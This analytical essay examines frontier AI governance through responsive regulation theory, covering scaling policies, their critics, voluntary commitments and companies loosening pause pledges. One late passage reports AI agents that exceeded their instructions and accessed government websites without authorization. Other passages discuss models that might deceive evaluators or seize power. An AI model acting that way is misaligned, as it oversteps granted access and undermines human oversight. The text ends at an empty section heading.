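Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen did much of the direct testing of responsive regulation, using business regulation in Australia. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked firms how an enforcement agency had reacted to them during an investigation, and how it had responded to their own reactions. They separated tit for tat from a "restorative" version of the theory, which draws on restorative justice's emphasis on dialogue and repairing harm.

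Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that tit for tat happened. Where it did, they found a small amount of evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, and none that it improved their attitudes. Restorative treatment had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. These findings give weak support to a theory that expects escalation and respectful treatment to work together. They don't clearly refute it either, because the effects of escalation cannot be observed when a regulator rarely escalates. The measures also relied on firms' own perceptions, and a firm that has just paid a fine may not describe the regulator fairly.

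Their research on the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law, is more encouraging. *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* reports a survey of 999 of the country's largest businesses about their internal compliance programmes. In another article, Parker and Nielsen report that fear of the ACCC had some influence on how businesses managed compliance. Businesses that saw the ACCC as strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes to it, but only a minority saw it as a responsive regulator. A business that already takes the law seriously may also be more inclined to think the regulator fair, so the influence may have run partly the other way.

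Evidence from other fields supports parts of the theory. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied pollution enforcement and found that fining one plant made the regulator more credible to every plant in its area. The other plants responded nearly as strongly as the one that was fined. This fits the claim that an agency can influence many firms with rare punishments, as long as the other firms find out about them.

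The evidence on third parties is less favourable. Ayres and Braithwaite describe Scholz's study of workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states. States that concentrated tough enforcement on the worst firms prevented injuries more effectively, as the theory predicts. But enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that workers may complain more where enforcement is already poor. They add that the study measured involvement by counting complaints, and that complaining is far less than the seat and legal powers they propose. Both points are reasonable, but they leave full tripartism largely untested.

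### Objections from practice

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that the pyramid focuses regulators too narrowly on whether a firm is cooperating. They wanted regulators to respond also to firms' attitudes and culture, the agency's own politics and resources, how regulatory tools interact, evidence of whether the regime works, and change over time. Some of their objections apply directly to AI. Firms may react more to competitors than to the regulator. And where the risk is catastrophic, a regulator may need to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid because it cannot wait to see whether a warning letter works.

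In *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), Parker studied the ACCC's campaign against price-fixing cartels. Fines large enough to deter a cartel may be more than a company can pay, so the ACCC also tried to persuade businesses that cartels were morally wrong. Many businesses disagreed, saw the criticism as unfair and could lobby to weaken the agency. Political support for treating cartels as serious wrongdoing was also weak. A regulator in this position can enforce firmly and risk losing its powers, or avoid conflict and stop presenting the offence as morally wrong. An AI regulator could face the same choice if lawmakers admired the labs or thought there was a race to win.

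British financial regulation before 2008 shows the risk of relying on broad principles. The Financial Services Authority relied heavily on general duties, such as acting with integrity, and left firms largely free to decide how to meet them. Black, in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), pointed out that this approach can build trust between regulators and firms but also needs trust to work. Enforcement was also difficult, because firms would not take the principles seriously without it but would demand detailed rules if there was too much. After the banking crisis, the authority's chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Broad principles were not the only cause of the failure, since American regulators had much more detailed rules and also missed the crisis. But the British case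 shows that a regulator can keep assuming firms are acting in good faith after it should have started checking whether they are.

Other critics object to the bargaining itself. *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker 2021) reports Steve Tombs and David Whyte's argument that negotiated enforcement turns a political conflict between business and the public into a technical discussion. Their argument resembles the legitimation charge against AI governance research. Parker answers that the pyramid is only one chapter of the book, and that the theory also requires public interest groups to take part and hold both sides to account. That reading of Ayres and Braithwaite is fair, but it does not defend a regulator that adopts the cooperative lower rungs and leaves the public interest groups out.

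### The argument applied to frontier AI

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for AI in *From Principles to Rules*. Four of the five authors worked at GovAI. They ask whether the law should give frontier developers broad principles, such as a duty to make their systems safe and secure, or specific rules, such as a duty to test each model for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Compared with principles, rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking.

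They recommend that lawmakers begin mainly with mandatory principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee developers' compliance, and urgently build up the regulators' capacity. The regime should probably rely more on rules as knowledge improves, and some requirements could be rules from the start. The choice between principles and rules can differ by safety practice, and they discuss nine, including model evaluations and the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model).

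This position is more demanding than the one critics often attack. Schuett and colleagues want legal duties, and they assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest. They start with principles because they also assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. A legislature that fixed a testing protocol too early might oblige developers to run an obsolete test.

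The weak point is oversight, because Schuett and colleagues rely on regulators and outside parties to judge whether each developer has met a broad duty, while assuming that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They also assume that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That is plausible, since finding a flaw in a safety argument is easier than writing the standard for a good one, but a regulator cannot find the flaw without the underlying data. If the principles take effect without the new capacity, developers will in practice decide for themselves what "safe" means. Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

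In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a more cooperative and less compulsory scheme. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. In terms of the pyramid, the main sanction is the loss of that protection. This would worry a developer that expects large claims, but it would not affect one that never joined, which would face only the ordinary law.

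### Five conditions for cooperating first

The theory and its critics together imply that cooperation with frontier developers can lead to constraint only if the most severe sanction is credible, violations are likely to be detected, the parties deal with each other repeatedly, society can reverse the harm, and a third party has real power.

The top sanction has to be one that officials would use. A power to shut down a leading AI company may be as hard to use as the power to take a television station off the air, especially if customers and government departments depend on its models. Fines, orders to withhold a product and limits on particular uses would fill the gap below a shutdown. The EU's regime, in which fines back a code that developers helped to draft, comes closer to this than a policy a company can rewrite at will. A more severe sanction does not always help. Braithwaite himself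 argues in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) that the theory's claims can fail where the ultimate sanction is violence.

Evasion is harder to detect in AI than in a mine or a nursing home, where an inspector can walk around. A developer can train a model and use it internally for months before outsiders know it exists. The regulator therefore needs access to unreleased models and internal records, protection for employees who report problems, and staff who can understand what they are shown. If the developer can withdraw that access after a disagreement, the regulator can no longer detect evasion just when it has to decide whether to escalate.

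Frontier developers seem to meet the condition of repeated dealings, since they are few, release new models often, and deal with the same officials each time. But they may not expect this to last. Ball thinks the period after the transition to advanced AI may call for a different regime, in which case a promise of good treatment in later rounds may have little influence on them. A developer that believes the next few years will decide the contest gives less weight to later rounds than an electricity company does, so a regulator would have to rely more on checks before each major step than on penalties afterwards.

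Whether harm can be reversed matters because a regulator that trusts first will sometimes trust the wrong firm. Scholz considers it a strength of tit for tat that a persistent evader can exploit the regulator only once. That is tolerable if the result is 50 extra tons of pollution, but it may not be if a developer loses control of a system or publishes the weights of a dangerous model, which nobody can recall. For such cases the regulator should have the power to refuse permission in advance. This is compatible with responsive regulation, since Ayres and Braithwaite include drug regulators that can keep a product off the market among their benign big guns. Persuasion would remain a sensible first response to a late report or a badly documented test.

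The theory calls for an empowered third party to prevent capture. Braithwaite writes on his website, in *Responsive regulation*, that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. For frontier AI, the third party would need the same test results as the regulator, a place in the discussions, and the right to go to court when the regulator does nothing. An evaluator that a lab can dismiss does not have that power, and neither does a think tank that comments on a draft safety policy.

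## Scaling policies and the first dispute over them, 2023

In July 2023, governance researchers and lab employees published a joint proposal to give a regulator most of the powers in the enforcement pyramid, including the power to revoke a licence. Two months later, METR (then called ARC Evals) and Anthropic set out the responsible scaling policy (RSP), which a company could adopt without waiting for any government. Some critics of the July proposal thought it demanded too much, and others too little. The main worry among critics of the RSP was that it would make continued scaling look safe.

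### A joint proposal from researchers and labs

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments should regulate highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They gave three reasons. First, developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and may not notice a dangerous capability. Second, they struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. Third, models can spread beyond their intended users. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them online.

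Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules for development as well as use. Experts, companies and consumer representatives would help write safety standards. Regulators would get information through mandatory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. To get companies to comply, a government could use voluntary certification, fines, exclusion from the market, or licences to release or even train a model. Under the first set of standards, a developer would test for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside experts, and use the results to decide whether and how to release the model. If it could not be confident enough that it had reduced a severe risk, it should withhold the model and consider deleting it.

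"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. But it also argued that only the riskiest AI activities warranted licences, and that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers excessively.

Eight of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere. A ninth worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI, and four listed an affiliation with GovAI. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The authors did not write on behalf of their employers, and not all of them endorsed every claim, but OpenAI lists the paper on its publications page.

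Jeremy Howard, a founder of the machine learning group fast.ai, had given feedback on the ideas and thought they went too far. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than a computer or a pen. He thought a regulator could prevent misuse only by keeping the full model from the public and letting people use it through a restricted service. He expected this to give the few companies with full access an enormous advantage and everyone else a reason to steal their models. He also thought a licensing board would be an obvious target for regulatory capture. He preferred to regulate dangerous uses, and pointed out that many of the authors had ties to OpenAI and Google.

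Anderljung and colleagues had conceded part of this, warning that licences could concentrate power in the licensed companies and that regulators who rely on industry's expertise may come to favour industry. Howard's claim that developing a model cannot itself do harm is less convincing. He also says that people can easily copy models and will use bribery or blackmail to get them, which is a reason for a regulator to check a developer's security before it trains a dangerous model.

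A commentary on an AI safety forum, also called *Frontier AI Regulation*, makes the opposite complaint. It calls the proposals "unambitious" because they are half-hearted about licensing and do not say when a developer should stop training. Anderljung and colleagues' example of the worst kind of violation is a company that repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars in damage and ignores explicit instructions. The commentary objects that if a model might kill everyone, a regulator has to prevent the first violation.

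Two of the paper's authors replied. Justin Bullock agreed that the criticism was fair and said the group had been looking for points of agreement, not ambitious tools. Markus Anderljung thought society would need something like licensing, ideally also for training especially risky models, with cloud companies checking that large customers held a licence. He wrote that having many co-authors on a contentious topic often leads to "recommendations being weaker than they otherwise would be", but that the broad coalition was worth it.

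This is direct evidence for part of the accommodation charge, since a lead author says stronger measures are needed than the ones he published. It does not show that the labs weakened the proposals, since the group also included academics, lawyers and think tank staff. The labs may not have opposed licensing, because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for it at a Senate hearing in May. Anderljung said another reason for restraint was that people may suspect the motives of companies that call loudly for onerous rules.

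Jess Whittlestone, another lead author, asked for more than the joint paper did. She wrote in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch* that some form of licensing would probably be necessary and that industry had a clear conflict of interest over the details. She suggested that developers could remain liable for some harms even after meeting the licence conditions. Licensing also remained on the agenda in Washington. The Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group, reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a bipartisan framework in September that included licences for AI training.

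### How the first scaling policies worked

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things that an RSP should cover:

- limits, meaning the observations that would show that further scaling is unsafe;
- protections, meaning the safeguards that the company needs at its current level;
- evaluation, meaning the tests that would give early warning;
- response, including whether the company is prepared to pause until its safeguards improve;
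- accountability, including how outsiders can check compliance and criticise changes.

One of METR's examples is a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Its developer would need to ensure that users could not get this help and that nobody could steal the weights. If the developer could not prevent misuse, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it could and stop developing such models until its security had improved.

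Anthropic had published its own policy a week earlier, on 19 September. The policy (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophes that a model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

| Level | Model | Security | Conditions for deployment |
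|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous capabilities, but too unreliable to be useful; Anthropic's models in 2023 | Protection against opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, published documentation |
| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or a low level of autonomy | Criminals and terrorists unlikely to steal the weights; states able to do so only at significant expense | Leading experts try to obtain catastrophic help from the model and fail |
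| ASL-4 | Anthropic to define before training an ASL-3 model | To be defined | To be defined |

Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could meet the requirements for their level. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. Most of the ASL-2 measures overlapped with commitments that it and other companies had made at the White House in July. Anthropic intended ASL-3 to be harder to meet and expected it to become a binding limit within a year or two. In its announcement, Anthropic assured customers that the policy would not change how they used Claude.

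The promise to pause depended on testing models in time. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without improvements in training methods. It planned to test whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. It aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous.

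If *D* is the dangerous amount, the test is meant to trigger at *D*/6. In the worst case, a model is just below that at one test, and the next test comes at four times as much, or 2*D*/3. The test then triggers while the model is still a third below the danger point. But if Anthropic has misjudged the test and it triggers only at *D*/3, a model just below the trigger at one test could reach 4*D*/3, past the danger point, before the next. The margin therefore relied on an estimate of *D*, which nobody had observed.

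Anthropic also kept the main decisions for itself. If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it decided the test had been, it could write new tests and resume training. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could substantially loosen the restrictions in consultation with governments.

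### Campos and the comparison with risk management

Simeon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies for about ten months, argued that RSPs omit steps that other dangerous industries treat as basic. He compared METR's five components with ISO 31000, a general international standard for risk management. Under the standard, an organisation first sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of the risks it will accept. It then searches systematically for things that could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and reduces the risks until they are within the limit. It monitors the risks throughout and reports to the people affected.

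Campos first objected that RSPs state no tolerable level of risk and give no probabilities. They set thresholds for what a model can do, without showing that a model below the threshold is safe enough. Anthropic, for instance, called an ASL-3 model "unlikely" to survive by itself in the real world, which Campos said could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. In his view, if an accident happened after a company had called it unlikely, outsiders could never tell whether the company had been careless or unlucky. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, require reactor designs with a theoretical chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year.

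Campos found the same gap in a test that ARC Evals had suggested for biological weapons. The test would trigger if a model made most people with a life sciences degree about as effective at developing such weapons as specialists with PhDs. He asked why the threshold should be "most", and whether it would be acceptable for a model to help only 10% of them. Answering that requires first deciding how many deaths, at what probability, are too many.

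He also faulted RSPs for testing for a few known dangers without systematically searching for others, such as those that arise when several capabilities combine. He pointed out that the failures at Fukushima and Chernobyl surprised engineers.

Campos's other main objection was to an exception METR suggested, which would let a developer continue scaling if it thought that other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and government that its own scaling was no longer safe. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and said that it effectively voided the commitment, because every lab thinks it is one of the good ones. He thought that having to inform the government would do little to deter a company if the government had been passive enough to make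 the exception seem necessary. He acknowledged that Anthropic's emergency provision was a weaker version of the clause.

The criticism of vague thresholds is hard to answer, but probabilities might not have been much better in 2023. Engineers can test pumps and valves, but nobody had comparable data on how often a language model would lead to an attack. Campos replied that nuclear engineers had also started with little data, in the 1970s, and had improved by making estimates anyway. When he informally polled forecasters and safety researchers he knew, some put the annual chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction above 1%, and as high as 5%. Such a poll can't establish the figure. Campos wanted an independent panel to publicly estimate, among other things, how likely Russia or China was to steal an ASL-3 model and what might follow.

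METR shared some of his doubts. It warned that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and that researchers might not be able to build tests that catch the warning signs without constant false alarms.

### The name, and the case against scaling at all

Campos thought the name was misleading too, because "responsible scaling" implies to the public, before anyone has run a test, that the company will scale and will do so responsibly. He proposed "voluntary safety commitments" instead, along with a plain statement that governments should not adopt them as policy. The essay *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* suggests "Conditional Pause Commitments". It also quotes Oliver Habryka, who complained that people were confusing the one real RSP, Anthropic's, with an ideal version that some ARC Evals staff had in mind. This confusion could let a defender answer criticism of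 the real policy by describing the ideal one.

ControlAI, which formed in October 2023, built a campaign on the objection to scaling. The British government was about to host an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and ControlAI wanted to stop the summit from endorsing RSPs. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* says that the policies would let labs make their models more powerful "without limits or guardrails". This is unfair to Anthropic's policy, which contained both, although Anthropic had set them itself and could change them.

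The campaigners had a better argument about what happens when the evidence is unclear. A pause stops developers until they can show that the next step is safe, whereas an RSP lets them continue until a test shows danger, so an inconclusive test, or one that nobody thought to run, does not stop them. The full pause described in the essay *We're Not Ready* would cover general improvements beyond the best existing models, production of the chips most useful for training, and important advances in algorithms. It would end only when developers clearly knew how to go somewhat further at negligible risk of catastrophe. The essay calls it plausible that pauses, or pauses alternating with small steps forward, should last for decades.

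The two approaches are more similar for more dangerous models, because Anthropic expected that the higher safety levels might require positive evidence that a model was safe. It had not yet written those requirements in 2023.

The critics had some public support. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported a poll by ControlAI and YouGov in which 60% of people in Britain endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. ControlAI also claims that its campaign kept scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué, but offers no evidence that the campaign was the cause. The critics had a smaller, more easily confirmed success on 26 October, when METR revised its page because readers worried that it seemed to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or for a reliable global pause. In the revised paragraph, METR says it expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

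### The defence

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, of which ARC Evals was part, had developed much of the thinking behind RSPs. He conceded to critics that voluntary policies would probably not be universal or properly overseen, and that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He thought that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately, and that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce the risk further than even very good RSPs. He did not want a pause to be the only option, because it would have significant drawbacks and seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He also thought that if only Western countries paused and chip production continued, development might move elsewhere or catch up quickly later.

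Christiano estimated that very good RSPs could reduce the risk perhaps tenfold. Even then, he said, people could reasonably object that a private company that causes a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible", and pessimists might think that more than 10% would remain. He later explained that the tenfold figure assumed internationally coordinated regulation, so it is not much of a guide to what companies would achieve by themselves.

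Christiano supported RSPs anyway because he expected them to make regulation easier. He thought they would show lawmakers what companies could already do and give critics a specific text to criticize. They would also help legitimize the idea that developing AI safely may require serious precautions. Critics feared that the same documents would legitimize scaling. Both effects are possible, since an official can read an RSP as proof that the danger is real or as proof that the company has it under control. Christiano said that he was not a policy expert and was relying partly on the impressions of better-informed people. In his experience, people usually discussed voluntary RSPs where the likely alternative was less action, not more.

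Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended RSPs in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) and disclosed that he had helped draft the company's policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP. He thought that advocates of a pause had no coherent policy to offer, whereas a lab or a legislature could adopt an RSP. He told people who wanted a permanent stop that it was not yet realistic, and that the best route to one was probably an RSP with conditions that nobody could meet.

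Hubinger's plan relied on two kinds of test: whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and whether it would try. He thought careful work could make the first kind reliable, but nobody yet knew how to do the second well. Early RSPs would therefore use the first kind and openly leave a gap for the second. Governments would then turn the policies into law, while researchers learned to understand models' inner workings well enough to rule out deception. By the time a model might be able to seize power from humans, the law would forbid further scaling until its developer had passed a test based on that understanding.

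Hubinger gave political reasons to start with companies. Governments find it easy to act when 80% of an industry has accepted a standard and the other 20% is pressing ahead without it. Early successes also bring more influence, as they do for American presidents who get bills through Congress. But lawmakers can treat an early success as a reason to move on, and a small group of AI researchers has few of a president's tools for keeping their attention.

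Hubinger also saw an advantage in applying the strictest conditions only to future models, since companies give up future profits more readily than present ones. This makes an RSP easier to adopt, but also easier to abandon, because the profits are no longer distant when a condition finally applies, and a company facing no penalty can rewrite its promise. Hubinger's plan avoids this problem only if governments act before the strictest conditions take effect. Later, in the comments on his post, a reader accepted that RSPs might be pauses done right if governments enforced them, but not if they were voluntary. Hubinger replied that government action had been part of the plan from the start.

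### Predictions in the dispute

Some of the disagreement was about values, including how much risk a company may impose on everyone else, and later events could not settle that. Much of the rest was about what companies and governments would do. METR presented its expectations as realistic hopes, and Hubinger described one way things could go well, so the claims in the table are firmer than the ones they made.

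| Prediction | Source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Within a few months, more than one developer will adopt a reasonably strong RSP | METR | Other developers publish nothing, or only vague policies |
| Outside criticism and practice will make RSPs stronger | METR | Developers weaken or remove important commitments |
| Labs will not adopt ambitious policies unless governments intervene | Campos | Several labs voluntarily accept limits that cost them a lot |
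| An RSP will make a developer more likely to pause if its safeguards are not ready | Christiano | A developer reaches a threshold unprepared, then continues or moves the threshold |
| Governments will use RSPs as a basis for binding rules | Hubinger | Years pass without such rules, or the rules let each company choose its own limits |
| Labs will push for a weak version, and policymakers will probably accept it | Campos | Lawmakers adopt requirements that the labs opposed |
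| Researchers will be able to verify that a model is not deceptive before models can take over | Hubinger | Models approach that level and no such test exists |

The first of these had an early, partial answer. *On the UK Summit* reports that the biggest labs, even Meta, published safety policies for the Bletchley meeting in November, but those policies were not necessarily strong. Companies later kept some of their commitments and rewrote others.

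In a reply to Campos, a supporter of RSPs agreed that the existing policies were inadequate, but said the real disagreement was about whether governments would get another chance to improve on them. The supporter expected AI's growing economic importance to create repeated opportunities for new rules. Campos thought dangerous models might arrive before lawmakers could revise a weak first law. A modest first law would do little harm if governments had more opportunities to improve on it, but its content would be decisive if they had only one.

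Christiano, a designer of RSPs, predicted that they would make effective regulation more likely, which is as hard to check as the critics' claim that they displace it. His prediction would gain support if officials used a company's RSP to justify a stricter law. If officials dropped a demand for licences and cited RSPs as the reason, that would count against RSPs by his own standard, because he wrote that he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they made regulation harder.

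## What the voluntary commitments delivered, 2023 to 2026

Two months before Anthropic published its first scaling policy, it joined other American developers in making a broader set of voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to them on 21 July 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

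### Eight promises to the White House

The companies promised to have staff and outsiders try to make their models misbehave before release, to share information about risks, to protect the weights of unreleased models, and to make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change. The companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, which were to last only until laws on the same subjects took effect.

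Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models, which the signers defined as more powerful than the best models of the day. The promise to test models before release therefore did not cover GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling.

The companies did not have to report their progress, so outsiders had to judge it from what the companies chose to publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a rubric for the eight commitments and scored all sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

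A zero can mean that a company protects its weights badly, or that it protects them well but publishes nothing about it. Companies have some reason to stay silent, since a detailed account of a security system helps people who want to break into it. Still, outsiders, including rivals deciding how much to spend on their own security, could not tell a careful company from a careless one.

The high scores are also ambiguous, because the audit cannot show how much of the work resulted from the commitments. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 and published some of their findings in March 2023, four months before it signed the commitments. Signing may have kept it from dropping the practice later.

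Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported in 2024 that the United States still had no binding rules to make companies keep their commitments. Several people told the outlet that the commitments were still a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in use.

### The Seoul commitments

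In May 2024, at the Seoul summit that followed the Bletchley meeting, sixteen companies signed a more specific set of promises. Nine of them had also signed in Washington. The newcomers included xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Only a few developers had already made such a promise in their own policies. On paper, it now applied to most of the industry, although each company would set its own limit.

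Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, probably because of the deadline. But only twelve companies had published one by December 2025, so at least four signers had not. xAI released a draft in time for the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for completing it, and published the full version in August 2025.

Companies also disagreed with outsiders about what they had promised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish safety documentation for it until weeks later. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them.

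In late 2025, Lily Stelling, Simeon Campos and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored 52%. Hardly any company had quantified the risk it would tolerate or specified the capability at which it would pause development. Campos had already complained about the lack of quantified risk tolerances in 2023, so the criteria partly reflect his view of what a framework should contain. The scores also covered only what companies wrote, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework.

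### What happens if a rival moves first

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not settled what a company should do if it stopped and its competitors did not. Three leading developers addressed this in their own policies, and all three gave themselves more discretion.

| Developer | Earlier position | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: release a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower, and stop developing it if the risk is "critical" | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
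| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if a model nears a dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready | February 2025: may make its adoption of the framework's measures depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause scaling or delay deployment if the safeguards are not ready | October 2024: may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |

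OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind reasoned that some precautions do society little good unless every developer takes them.

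All three rely on an argument about added risk. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, a second model that offers the same help may not make an attack much more likely. This argument is reasonable for that kind of misuse but less convincing for theft or loss of control, because each additional system is one more that someone could steal or that its developer could lose control of.

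The clauses can also trigger one another. Suppose developers rate their safeguards out of 10, and each is willing to drop to one point above its least careful rival. If one company releases a model with safeguards at 3, the others can drop from 8 to 4 and still truthfully say they are more careful than that company. The least careful developer has then set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's requirement of a public announcement would at least let outsiders see this happening.

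### Anthropic withdraws the pause promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic used version 3 of its policy to withdraw its 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Firstpost quotes the company as saying it would "no longer abide by" the commitment.

In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, a system of published risk reports with provisions for outside review, and an appendix on competitors. Time reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A rival's progress could therefore now release the company from stopping. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

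Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that it had hoped for. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reports that the company also blamed greater competition and the lack of effective regulation.

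In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development across the whole frontier.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken a promise, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Many of them now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. They also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

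Anthropic's argument about a lone pause may well be right. But the company already had competitors when it made its promise to pause in 2023, and people relied on that promise because they expected it to hold when stopping became expensive. Anthropic never announced a pause under the old wording, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its word. A defender could argue that regular risk reports, open to outside reviewers, are worth more than a pause clause that only the company could interpret. The reports give critics more information, but they do not oblige Anthropic to stop when a reviewer finds a problem.

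### Costly safeguards and withheld models

The best case for the frameworks comes from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. Its policy required them because it could not rule out that the model could give substantial help with chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established this. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller models that screen users' prompts and the main model's responses. In Anthropic's earlier research, a version of these classifiers had increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24%. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent, again without firm evidence that the model was dangerous.

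Even in this case, Anthropic met a costly standard partly by making it easier. Eight days before the release, it revised its policy and narrowed the security part of ASL-3, so the company no longer had to be able to stop theft by certain employees who worked with the systems that process the weights.

In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that a week later the company held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems,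 said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

These decisions slowed OpenAI in a close race. A company with no safety framework might have made them too, because customers do not want an agent that breaks into websites. OpenAI had also just had to explain several such incidents to the public, and its president was due at the White House the next day.

### The White House accords of 2026

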